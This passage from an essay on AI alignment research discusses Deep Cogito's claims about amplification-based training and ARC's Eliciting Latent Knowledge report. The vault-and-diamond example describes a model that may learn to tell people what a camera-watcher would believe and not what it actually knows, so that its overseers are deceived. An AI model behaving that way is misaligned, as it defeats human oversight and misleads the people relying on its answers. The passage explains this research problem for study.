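In Deep Cogito's own tests, its first models beat the best open models of the same size on most standard benchmarks. Its 671-billion-parameter model matched DeepSeek's latest reasoning model with 60 per cent shorter reasoning. All eight sizes together cost less than $3.5 million to train, starting from models that other companies had pretrained. The company's announcements report no tests of whether the models' honesty or willingness to accept correction had changed.

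Even the evidence on ability is incomplete, because Deep Cogito did not report results from the same training without the loop. Some of the improvement may come from its data or other parts of the training. AlphaGo Zero and MuZero are better evidence that amplifying and distilling can make a system stronger. Deep Cogito did use the loop on language models and call it an alignment strategy, but without the overseer on whom Christiano's argument for safety depends.

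Deep Cogito's third announcement, *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025), no longer mentions iterated distillation and amplification. It attributes the model's short reasoning to process supervision, which means giving feedback on the reasoning steps. The marketplace OpenRouter lists the model as trained by "self play with reinforcement learning", but the announcement doesn't say this.

### From splitting questions to eliciting knowledge

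By the end of 2021, Christiano was working on a different problem at ARC. That December, he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on how to elicit the information a model has learned if people can't check its answers.

In the report's main example, an AI system operates a vault that holds a diamond, and people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. A model that predicts the camera's output may contain information about the picture, because it needs that information to predict correctly. The people see a diamond and approve the plan, as the scorers in the water-supply example approved the perfect readings.

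Developers could train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" on cases where people know the truth. The model might learn to answer from the information it has, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both methods give the right answer in every case that people can check, so the training can't distinguish them. They differ only when the camera image is misleading, which is when the answer matters most.

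Amplification and debate were meant to help people understand such cases. The report considers the general approach of having AI systems improve people's understanding until they can spot the trick themselves. It objects that training a network may discover things more efficiently than any reasoning people can follow. The helpers might then need far longer to work out what the model has already learned, and developers who waited for them would fall behind. The objection bears on Christiano's earlier condition that the amplified overseer must be at least as well informed as the system it judges. The new research looks for ways to get the model's knowledge from it directly, so that the overseer doesn't have to rediscover it.

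In his 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano described a future that would make this important. He thought the usual failure would be for the world to "gradually drift off the rails", with humans having "less and less idea what's going on", rather than a war between people and machines. He compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions never lead to anything, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.
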